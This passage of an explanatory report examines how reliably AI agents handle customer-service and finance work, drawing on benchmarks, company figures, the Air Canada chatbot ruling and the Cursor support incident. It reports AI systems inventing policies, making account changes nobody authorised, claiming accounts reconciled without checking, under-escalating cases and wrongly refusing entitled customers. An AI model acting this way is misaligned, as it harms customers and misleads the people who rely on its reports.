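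Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The models mostly handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Newer models were less overconfident but still not good at identifying their own failures. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right results from wrong ones. Organisations that review only the cases their agents escalate could therefore miss errors. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

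The headline comparison between reliability and accuracy is unclear because accuracy had far more room to rise. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference in room to rise is partly because an agent that nearly always fails still counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, not far below the 0.85 of the most accurate.

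The components are more informative. Between the same two agents, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.81, while overall consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. So the better agent succeeds far more often and estimates its chances of success much more realistically, but its behaviour is only slightly more repeatable.

According to the tracker, the researchers later added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models to their results. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other, so a company can't assume that an agent that is consistent in one job will be consistent in another. The researchers also corrected their formula for consistency of outcome, which had given zero to any task without a unanimous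 result. Figures from the first draft of the study therefore understate how consistent the agents were.

The test has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover little of what businesses delegate, each model ran with only one set of surrounding software, and an older language model, GPT-4o, judged the rule violations. None of the 15 models belongs to the GPT-6 generation. A model capable enough to be 100% accurate would be reliable by definition, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from that point and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways.

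They also argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. That is sensible for payments, but it seems too strict for a task such as sorting incoming email, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, gives newer models questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. It tests single answers from a model, without tools or several steps of work.

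The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the drop occurs because small error rates compound. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, four independent answers will all be right only about 89% of the time.

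Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if, in May or June 2026, at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so these figures don't mean that the best models get 3% of ordinary easy questions wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the following months. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a model that failed a question once by bad luck will often get it right the next time.

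The exam also partly supports the view that more capable models are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues measured the gap between solving a group of questions at least once and solving it every time, which ranged from 80 points for one model to under 8 for the best. At least on easy questions, the leading models are much more consistent than the weaker ones, a more encouraging result than Princeton's on longer tasks. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A company whose agent reads scanned invoices or photographs of damaged goods should therefore be more cautious than one whose agent reads only typed messages.

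### One mistake, thousands of times

When a shop replaces twenty employees with one agent, the same model reads the same instructions in every case. If it misreads a clause about sale items, it can make the same mistake for every customer who returns one. Twenty employees would also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to all misread the same clause, because they learned the job at different times and get tired on different days.

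Human examiners can be very inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which argues for AI-run exams, cites work from 1912–13 in which teachers marking identical papers gave marks dozens of points apart. In a more recent study, 28 people grading programming work with a shared marking guide showed almost no agreement, and often disagreed with their own earlier marks. Such inconsistency is a flaw, but disagreement can alert someone to a problem, whereas an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time may look as though it is following a rule.

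*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programming work. No person reviewed the grades before the system recorded them. Students made 23 appeals, and 13 of these came from a single recurring error, which staff then corrected for every affected student. Once someone finds a repeated mistake, they can fix its cause and search the records for every similar case. But finding this one depended on appeals, and few students appeal against a mark that is too high.

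Repeating the same mistake also makes losses less stable. The shop in the earlier example handles 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40, and gets 2% of them wrong. If employees make these mistakes independently, the daily number will usually be between 11 and 29. If an agent's mistakes all come from the clause about sale items, which normally account for 2% of returns, it also makes 20 on an ordinary day. But if sale items make up 30% of returns after the January sales, it makes 300, and the money wrongly refunded rises from $800 to $12,000, although the agent hasn't changed. A test in November would have found only the usual 2% error rate.

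Repeated errors may also lean in one direction. In de la Gueronniere's test, when the leading models made a wrong decision about flags and notifications, they did too little 74% of the time, for instance by lowering a case's priority or failing to escalate it. If some employees escalate too much and others too little, the total workload may be about right, though individual customers still suffer. If an agent consistently escalates too little, fewer cases reach the queue than should, and this can be mistaken for good performance.

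People can share errors too, for example when everybody follows a training manual that is wrong. But a company can't count on models from different developers to vary in their mistakes as its employees once did. When leading models from different developers failed the same task in de la Gueronniere's test, they had at least one identical wrong entry 74% of the time, compared with 32% for unrelated tasks in the same field.

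## Customer service: answers, refunds and account changes

A customer-service agent may do anything from quoting a returns deadline to closing a bank account. The simplest task is answering questions from published policy. Agents with wider permissions change bookings and delivery addresses, issue refunds, order replacement cards, open disputes over card payments and cancel subscriptions. Companies seldom publish how much of each kind of work their agents finish alone. They mostly publish counts of conversations, in which a question about opening hours counts the same as a dispute over $2,000.

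### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. These recruits worked alongside the assistant, whose workload kept growing, although many outlets reported the change as a retreat from AI. That November, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved the company $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

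Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence helps Klarna double revenues with half the staff* reports that Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 in three years, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. That figure covers every department, so it is weak evidence about customer service. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for an assistant that acts on the consumer's behalf. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes it handling returns and bookings and drafting emails for the user to approve. A shop's refund agent may therefore have to deal with a customer's agent.

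In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of new AI technology, including a voice bot on its phone lines. It later withdrew the plan and called the announcement an error, but then reportedly made a much larger cut. IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026) attributes the reversal to protests and to evidence that call volumes hadn't fallen as expected, while The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* mentions only pressure from the finance union.

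By May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The bank had publicly reversed a cut of 45 jobs in Australia that a union was contesting. But the same article cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people who staffed the bank's online chat through Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg, had lost their jobs.

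Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of Agentforce, the agent product it also sells to other companies. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of these people to other departments, so not all of them lost their jobs. Information Age, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft's customer-service workforce, including contractors, had shrunk from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years.

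These companies either sell AI products or have reason to present themselves as leaders in AI. Their figures cover staffing and savings but don't show how often customers got the right answer.

### What counts as resolved

The usual measure of success is the resolution rate, the share of cases closed without an employee's help. It is easy to calculate because the software records whether an employee joined the conversation, but it does not measure whether the answer was right. Intercom, a support-software company that has charged its clients for each resolution, has counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help.

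Suppose an AI agent closes 900 of 1,000 chats without help from an employee. Of those 900 customers, 700 get the right result, 80 leave believing a wrong answer, and 120 give up. The resolution rate is 90%, but the agent handles only 70% of the chats correctly. The company could raise the resolution rate further by making it harder to reach a person.

A company learns more by counting how many customers make contact again within a week or so, by any route, because a customer who gives up on a chat may phone instead. Commonwealth Bank had a rough check like this in 2025, since staff should have had fewer calls to answer if its voice bot had been handling callers' problems as well as the bank hoped. Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant had cut repeat enquiries by 25%, which is more informative than the number of conversations. But repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up on getting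 help, and the company then sees the loss only in closed accounts or disputed payments.

### What customers and staff gain

Speed is the clearest benefit to customers. Klarna reported in 2024 that its assistant settled a typical request in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. It also said that the assistant worked at any hour and in more than 35 languages, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. These are the company's own figures, with no comparison group. Still, a customer who needs a lost card blocked at midnight is better served by an adequate agent than by waiting until morning for an excellent employee.

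The best field evidence comes from AI that advises employees. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could edit or ignore. Those with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. Workers kept some of the improvement when the assistant was out of service, so they had apparently learned from it.

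Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. This makes the study far stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure in a press release. The results don't carry over directly to agents that act alone, because an employee saw every suggestion before the customer did. An agent that takes the easy cases could also make work harder for the remaining staff by leaving them the difficult or angry customers, which is a different change from the one studied.

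Employees misquote policies too. If they get 4% of refunds wrong and an AI agent gets 3% wrong, customers are better off with the AI agent, as long as somebody can correct its mistakes. Few companies seem to have measured their employees' error rate.

### Two invented policies

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. Air Canada refused the reduction, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

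In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission", and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

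The decision is narrower than many accounts suggest. It doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't hold that a company must pay for every chatbot error. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. An airline that could show careful testing might do better. The tribunal also didn't consider whether the chatbot used a language model, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot only gave information, so the case doesn't settle who is liable when an agent cancels the wrong ticket.

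In April 2025 an AI system answering support emails for Cursor, a code editor made by the company Anysphere, told a customer about a rule that did not exist. Users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to the support address, the AI system sent a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. The logouts actually came from a fault in a recent change to the software. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and several users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, refunded the customer and said that the company would label AI replies to support emails.

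The invented rule gave customers a reason to leave because it made a software bug look deliberate. Both mistakes came to light because somebody lost out and objected. An invented discount could go unnoticed for much longer if the agent can also grant it.

### Mistakes with real policies and real accounts

Most of an agent's mistakes probably involve rules that do exist. They differ a good deal in who is likely to notice them.

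| Error | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | The agent describes a device limit that doesn't exist | The customer objects or leaves |
| Correct policy, wrong case | The agent applies the rule for sale items to a full-price kettle | A complaint if the customer loses by it, otherwise nothing |
| Wrong account change | The agent cancels the wrong one of two bookings | The customer finds out at the airport |
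| Disclosure of personal data | The agent reads out the address of another customer with the same name | Possibly none, since the person affected isn't in the conversation |
| Failure to escalate | The agent keeps suggesting a restart to someone reporting fraud | The customer tries another channel |
| False resolution | The customer closes the chat and gives up | None in the chat record |

An agent that checks identity can disclose an account to a stranger if it accepts the wrong person, or leave a customer without help if it rejects the right one. Telephone agents often reject genuine customers. Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench tests, tested voice agents from three providers on calls with accents, background noise and poor connections. It found that authentication was the main bottleneck, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code can't find the account.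 In early 2026 the voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions and 31–51% with clean sound, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying.

### How τ-bench marks a case

τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline from which the kettle refund came, tests whether an agent can carry out such requests. A language model plays the customer from hidden instructions, which Yao and colleagues wrote so that only one outcome is possible under the policy. The agent scores 1 or 0 for the final state of the database and 1 or 0 for giving the customer the required facts, and the benchmark multiplies the two scores. An agent that refunds the right item but also changes the customer's address scores zero, however good the conversation was.

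This scoring method catches wrong account changes very well but is weaker on the other errors in the table. Reading a record doesn't alter the database, so an agent could tell the customer a stranger's address and still get full marks. Inventing a rule lowers the agent's score only if the rule leads to a wrong change or replaces a required fact.

Agents have improved greatly on these tests. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt at the shop, airline and telephone-company tasks. Some of those tasks were faulty, and according to *J-tau* the way the benchmark combines its scores overstates some models' performance. Still, an agent given a short policy and a list of its tools can now do most of this work.

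### A bank with 698 documents

Real support staff rarely have the whole policy in front of them, so *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (word fragments) in total. The agent has to search these documents while it talks to the customer. It starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page won't know that it can, for example, order a replacement card.

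On average, each of the 97 tasks depends on 18.6 documents and needs between nine and ten tool calls. The longest needs 33 calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The simulated customers can also change the situation halfway through. After the agent has frozen three debit cards, one customer mentions that one of the cards has turned up in a jacket pocket.

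When Shi and colleagues published their results in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. GPT-5.2 also had the best result for completing the same task on all four attempts, 13.4% (13 of the 97 tasks), but it used a different search method.

The researchers then gave each model exactly the documents that the task required, so it did not need to search. The table compares these results with those from the best search method for all five models, which was to explore the documents as files with typed commands.

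| Model | Searching for documents | Required documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

When given every page it needed, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15 percentage points but still failed 60% of the tasks. Using the documents was therefore a bigger problem for that model than finding them. It had to work out which rule applied, combine rules from several pages, and carry out the steps in the right order. Gemini 3 Pro gained more, nearly 18 points, so the balance varies between models. Some of the gain may come from having less to misread, since supplying the necessary pages also spares the model the irrelevant ones. When the researchers gave models the entire collection at once, the best completed only about 12% of the tasks.

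On these figures, if a company's agent misapplies its policies, a better search system would help with some of the failures, but clearer rules or fewer exceptions between products would help more. The bank's documents may be harder to apply than a small shop's, because its products and policies were written to interact.

### How the banking agents failed

Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed runs and group them by cause. About 23% involved poor searching or unfounded assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and recommended several, although other kinds of account had bonuses too. Asking the customer one question would have prevented this mistake.

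In about 14.5% of failures, the agent missed how products affect one another. One customer wanted the highest interest rate on savings. Some documents advertised a savings account with a bonus rate for customers who also took out a particular credit card. Many agents recommended that combination, although another savings account paid more without any bonus. The agents had read accurate documents and described the bonus correctly, so the customer would have had no reason to doubt the advice.

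Another 5% or so of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. One customer asked to dispute a payment and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is open, but many agents handled the requests in that order, so the dispute blocked the increase. In about 4% of failures, agents accepted a customer's claim that contradicted the bank's system. The system showed that a dispute was still under review, but the customer said the bank had approved it, and many agents paid the credit. That share is small, but a dishonest customer could exploit the error repeatedly.

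These four groups make up less than half of the failures. Language models assigned the labels, so the percentages are approximate. The tasks seem mostly sound. Two reviewers checked each one, and the simulated customer made a serious mistake in only four of 194 sampled conversations.

### Scores since March 2026

The March results are out of date. Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5, using a standard set of search tools, completed 37.4% of tasks on one attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The best score has doubled in nine months, but the best agent still fails almost half of the tasks.

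Some of the rise comes from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a version with revised tasks and a corrected grader. The earlier grader had marked some runs as failures after the agent had recovered from a problem. The company reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, but the banking scores may have moved more because the banking test is only one part of that index. The company dropped the test from the index in September, so the ranking may lack some of the newest models.

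In Sierra's comparison of the runs, GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, about half as many as GPT-5.2, but worded them more precisely and searched again when the conversation changed. When a customer became frustrated, it looked up the rules for escalating the case, whereas weaker agents carried on as before. Many models did everything the customer asked and then something extra, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card. That is an account change nobody authorised, even if an employee might consider it helpful.

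The index replaced its banking tasks with a test of ordinary office software. The test has 657 workflows from Zapier, the automation company, set in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Zendesk. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that in July the models completed around 60% of the objectives in customer support, about twice the share in finance. Every model broke business rules, at rates from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task. By September, according to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could fully complete 41.6% of workflows across all six business functions in the test without breaking a rule.

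All these tests use a model with fairly simple surrounding software, which companies can extend. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, converted each written policy into a flowchart. Before the agent replied to the customer, a second language model worked out which step the case had reached and told the agent which came next. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the share of tasks completed on all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over the airline, shop and telephone-company tests. It rose from 19% to 61% for the telephone company and from 46% to 62% for the airline, but barely changed for the shop. The telephone company's policy has the most steps that must follow a set order.

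In a smaller test on shop tasks, Kang and colleagues put the same flowchart into the agent's own instructions, without the second model. The agent's success rate fell from 57.5% to 35%. A company that simply gives its agent a more detailed procedure could therefore cause it to complete fewer tasks.

Their results also show that, on the airline tasks, the unaided agent mostly failed customers who were entitled to what they asked for, although public attention tends to go to agents that give too much away. The agent was right on all four attempts in 75% of the cases where it should have refused a request, but in only 19% of those where it should have made a change.

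Another approach is to let the agent learn from corrections. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a memory system made by their own employer on the banking tasks. After each failure, Claude Sonnet 5 received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule. Its average success over four rounds, including the first, before it had learned anything, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. But the agent was given the same 97 tasks in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how much its rules would help with a new customer's problem. A real support desk would also have to pay someone to supply the corrections.

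### Why companies switch agents off

ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 people in charge of customer communications, run by Sinch, which sells communications software to businesses. In the survey, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent because of a failure of governance, meaning the rules and controls around it. The main reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or risk to the brand (22%) and the lack of an auditable record (16%). Nearly two-thirds had agents running, which is less than 74%, so either some companies had withdrawn their only agent or the 74% covers only those that had deployed one.

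The share was higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their controls as fully mature. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues that these organisations notice failures sooner rather than having more of them. That is plausible, because a company that never reads its agent's conversations won't find a leaked address that would make it switch the agent off.

The same figures fit other explanations. Organisations with mature controls may run more agents. If each agent had a 30% chance of being withdrawn, a company with two would have a 51% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with five would have an 83% chance. Some organisations may have built their controls because an agent had failed. Or the controls may prevent few failures. Morris remarks that if governance were the solution, the most mature teams would roll back less. Deciding between these explanations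 would require knowing how many agents each company ran and whether it built its controls before the failure.

The difference is only seven points, and it depends on companies' own opinions of their controls. Sinch also has an interest in the result, since Morris argues that communications software should supply many of the safeguards that companies' engineers now build themselves. A rollback doesn't mean that a company has given up on agents, as 98% of respondents were increasing their spending on AI. The survey counts pausing an agent for an afternoon after one bad reply the same as abandoning it after it exposed thousands of accounts.

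## Finance: invoices, bookkeeping, payments and compliance checks

Much finance work consists of comparing records until their totals agree, which looks suited to AI agents, although totals can agree when the records are wrong. If a company files an invoice under the wrong expense category, the bank balance is still correct and the supplier is still paid, but the accounts may be misleading for months.

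In finance departments, agents read supplier invoices, match them to orders, post entries in the ledger (the record of a company's transactions), remind customers who owe money and prepare monthly reports. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for narrower jobs, such as estimating costs at the end of a month and matching the invoices that companies in the same group send each other. Financial firms also have to check customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. According to Ruppert in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, American brokerage firms have told their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that they are beginning to explore agents that investigate fraud, monitor for money laundering and execute trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

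Firms rarely publish which steps a person still approves. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that run for hours on their own, but its chief analytics officer said that agents that run for longer weren't ready because of security concerns. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covers AI of all kinds. It reports rapid progress in banks' document processing, fraud detection and internal controls, and more caution about core financial decisions that affect customers.

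### One invoice, from the inbox to the bank statement

Suppose the shop that sold the kettle orders 200 more at $18 each. The supplier delivers 180 but invoices the shop for all 200, or $3,600.

The agent first has to read the invoice. Misreading the amount can be expensive, and so can missing the invoice number, because the business uses that number to recognise duplicate bills. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system that matches invoices to recorded expenses. In the session it reports, a reviewing step rejected the system's first three attempts to extract the missing invoice numbers, and the fourth succeeded. Without that review, the later steps would have run without an error message.

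The agent then identifies the supplier. Names vary between documents, so it might create a new record for "Northgate Kettles Ltd" when the shop already has one for "Northgate Kettles". If the shop's software looks for duplicates only within each supplier's record, it will miss a second copy of the bill. A fraudster can also email a convincing invoice with new bank details. The usual precaution is to phone the supplier on a number already on file. An agent that accepts the email as proof will pay the fraudster, and the shop may not find out until the real supplier sends a reminder weeks later.

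The shop then compares the invoice with the order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived, which accountants call a three-way match. An agent that checks only the order will find 200 kettles on both the order and the invoice, and overpay by $360. Some mismatches are legitimate, however. The system in *Team of Rivals* correctly left one $425 invoice unmatched because its payment fell in the following period. A company that judges its agent by the share of invoices matched may end up with an agent that matches invoices it should leave unmatched.

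Coding an invoice means deciding which account it belongs to. Kettles that the shop will sell are stock, while a kettle for the staff kitchen is an office expense. The agent can pay the right supplier the right amount and still choose the wrong account, and nobody outside the company has any reason to complain about that mistake.

A manager then approves the payment, or the software does if the amount is below a set limit. A manager who sees only a supplier's name, an amount and the word "matched" is unlikely to notice that 20 kettles are missing, though anyone who opens the warehouse record can spot the shortage in a minute.

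Finally, the money leaves the account, and at the end of the month the shop compares its ledger with the bank statement. This reveals a payment that appears in only one record, but not a bill paid and recorded twice, a payment to a fake supplier, or kettles misfiled under office expenses, because in each of those cases the two records agree.

### How January's mistake reaches December

Each month's accounts start from the previous month's closing balances. In bookkeeping, the size of an error matters as well as its likelihood, and an error can shrink, grow or stay the same from month to month.

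Suppose the shop pays $3,240 for the 180 kettles it received and sells 15 a month from January. Its accounts should show a cost of $270 each month. If the agent files the whole bill as an office expense in January, that month's profit is $2,970 too low and every later month's is $270 too high. The errors cancel out by December, so an accountant who looked only at the annual profit would not notice that the owner had used incorrect reports every month.

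Other errors grow over time. If an agent records a $500 monthly software bill as equipment and then copies the previous month's entry each month, the equipment account is $6,000 too high after a year, before depreciation. The earlier entries also make the treatment look correct. If an agent makes the books balance by adding an unexplained adjustment, the next month starts from totals that agree, and the cause of the original difference becomes harder to find.

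In 2025, Penrose, a New York research company, used a test called AccountingBench to see whether language models could close a company's books, meaning complete and check its accounts for each month. Penrose gave the models a year of a real software company's financial records and compared their results with a human accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The best results were within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but got worse as the year went on.

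A company that tried an agent for one month and saw an error of less than 1% might reasonably have extended the trial, but it could have predicted little about the twelfth month from the first. The test covered only one company, and the models are more than a year old. It shows how bookkeeping errors can build up, but it's a poor guide to how quickly they would with a current agent.

### Month-end work in July 2026

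A more recent test covers many more situations, though only one month at a time. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks at ten invented companies. Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, created it with Ramp, a finance-software company. Forty-two accounting experts wrote and solved the tasks and drew up an average of 13.7 criteria for each. The agents had to find the relevant spreadsheets, invoices and ledger records themselves, and the experts had planted contradictions in this material.

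Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, more than any other model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 completely solved the most tasks, meeting every criterion in at least one of eight attempts on 21.5% of them. No model completely solved more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts. On 58% of tasks, no model produced a complete solution in any attempt.

The agents are probably more consistent than the 2.6% suggests, because the language model that graded them sometimes rejected correct work. When the researchers compared its grading with that of experts, it had wrongly rejected 21 of 820 criteria that an answer had met, and one rejection is enough to fail an attempt. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria would pass about 77% of the time, and eight flawless answers would all pass only about 13% of the time. The real effect should be smaller, because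 the grader probably repeats its mistakes on the same ambiguous criteria. The 56.4% is much less sensitive to these mistakes because it gives partial credit.

The researchers also selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so the scores are lower than an agent would get on a typical day's bookkeeping. Accountants often need to ask people questions, but the researchers left out any task that required this. The scores therefore don't show how well an agent would recognise that it needs help.

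Benchek and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors in 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Between 59% and 79% of the failures, depending on the model, were errors of reasoning, and none came from misusing a tool. Typically the agent found the right documents and then used the wrong figure or rule. Ramp's more elaborate surrounding software, which checked tool calls and let agents delegate parts of the work, raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

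In one published example, a law firm had paid contract lawyers $23,500 and recorded it as an ordinary expense instead of a recoverable cost. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the ledger of recoverable costs with the matching account, found zero in both and reported that they reconciled. It hadn't opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees, and it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. Its report could still look convincing because it also correctly identified a labelling mistake worth $2,950.

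Other tests have found similar errors. In *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent running Kimi K3 had to file an alert listing which of three employees had contracts ending before a certain date. It found all three end dates and recovered from an error while creating the alert, but then filed the wrong record with a fluent, confident answer. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among the wrong attempts by Claude and GPT agents, 85% came from misreading the task or lacking professional judgement, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors but no fewer errors of reading and judgement. As agents improve, a reviewer who looks for broken formulas will therefore find fewer of them, even when the answer is wrong.

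### Simpler tasks and harder analysis

Agents do much better on single bookkeeping decisions. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a test in which models and outsourced accountants classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The models agreed with an independent panel of accountants more often than the outsourced accountants did. Digits ran the test and sells the AI ledger that came first, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

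ERP News reports that in an April 2026 test by DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, models scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did far worse on closing the month. In a later round, no model scored above 85% overall, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026). An average across such different tasks isn't much use to a company that wants to delegate only one of them.

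Financial analysis shows the same spread. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests agents on the work of junior analysts with 927 questions about public companies. The published scores come from a private set of 450 of these questions. An agent can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. An answer scores zero if it gets any essential fact wrong, and otherwise earns partial credit. Three language models grade the answers, and each agent attempts the test three times.

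On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. The best score varied widely across question types.

| Type of question | Best score by any model |
|---|---|
| Analysing a company's earnings | 84.8% |
| Finding and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Analysing disclosures in company filings | 74.5% |
| Comparing the values of similar companies | 52.0% |
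| Building a financial model, such as a valuation from future cash flows | 34.5% |

A company could sensibly let an agent collect reported figures for an analyst, who can check them against the filings. It would be unwise to rely on the agent's valuation of a takeover target without rebuilding much of it. Perfect answers were also less common than the headline score suggests. Vals AI gives two figures for how often the best model answered perfectly, 50.9% and 55.8%.

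The company has since replaced this version of the test, and the ranking doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Progress has been uneven. Gemini 4 Argon scored over 22 points higher than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.0%, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored less than three points higher than Fable 5. The accounting results from July are probably also somewhat out of date, though not every new model brings a large improvement.

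### When one agent requests and approves

Companies have long divided the work of making a payment among several people. The employee who requests it can't approve it, someone else releases the money, and ideally another person compares the ledger with the bank statement. Accountants call this separation of duties. It makes theft harder because a thief needs an accomplice, and it catches honest mistakes because a second person looks at the documents afresh.

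An agent that can both request and approve payments removes the protection of having different people do those jobs. If it mistakes a false invoice for a real one when requesting payment, it will probably approve the payment for the same reason. The records may still show a request followed by an approval, as they would if two careful employees had handled the invoice.

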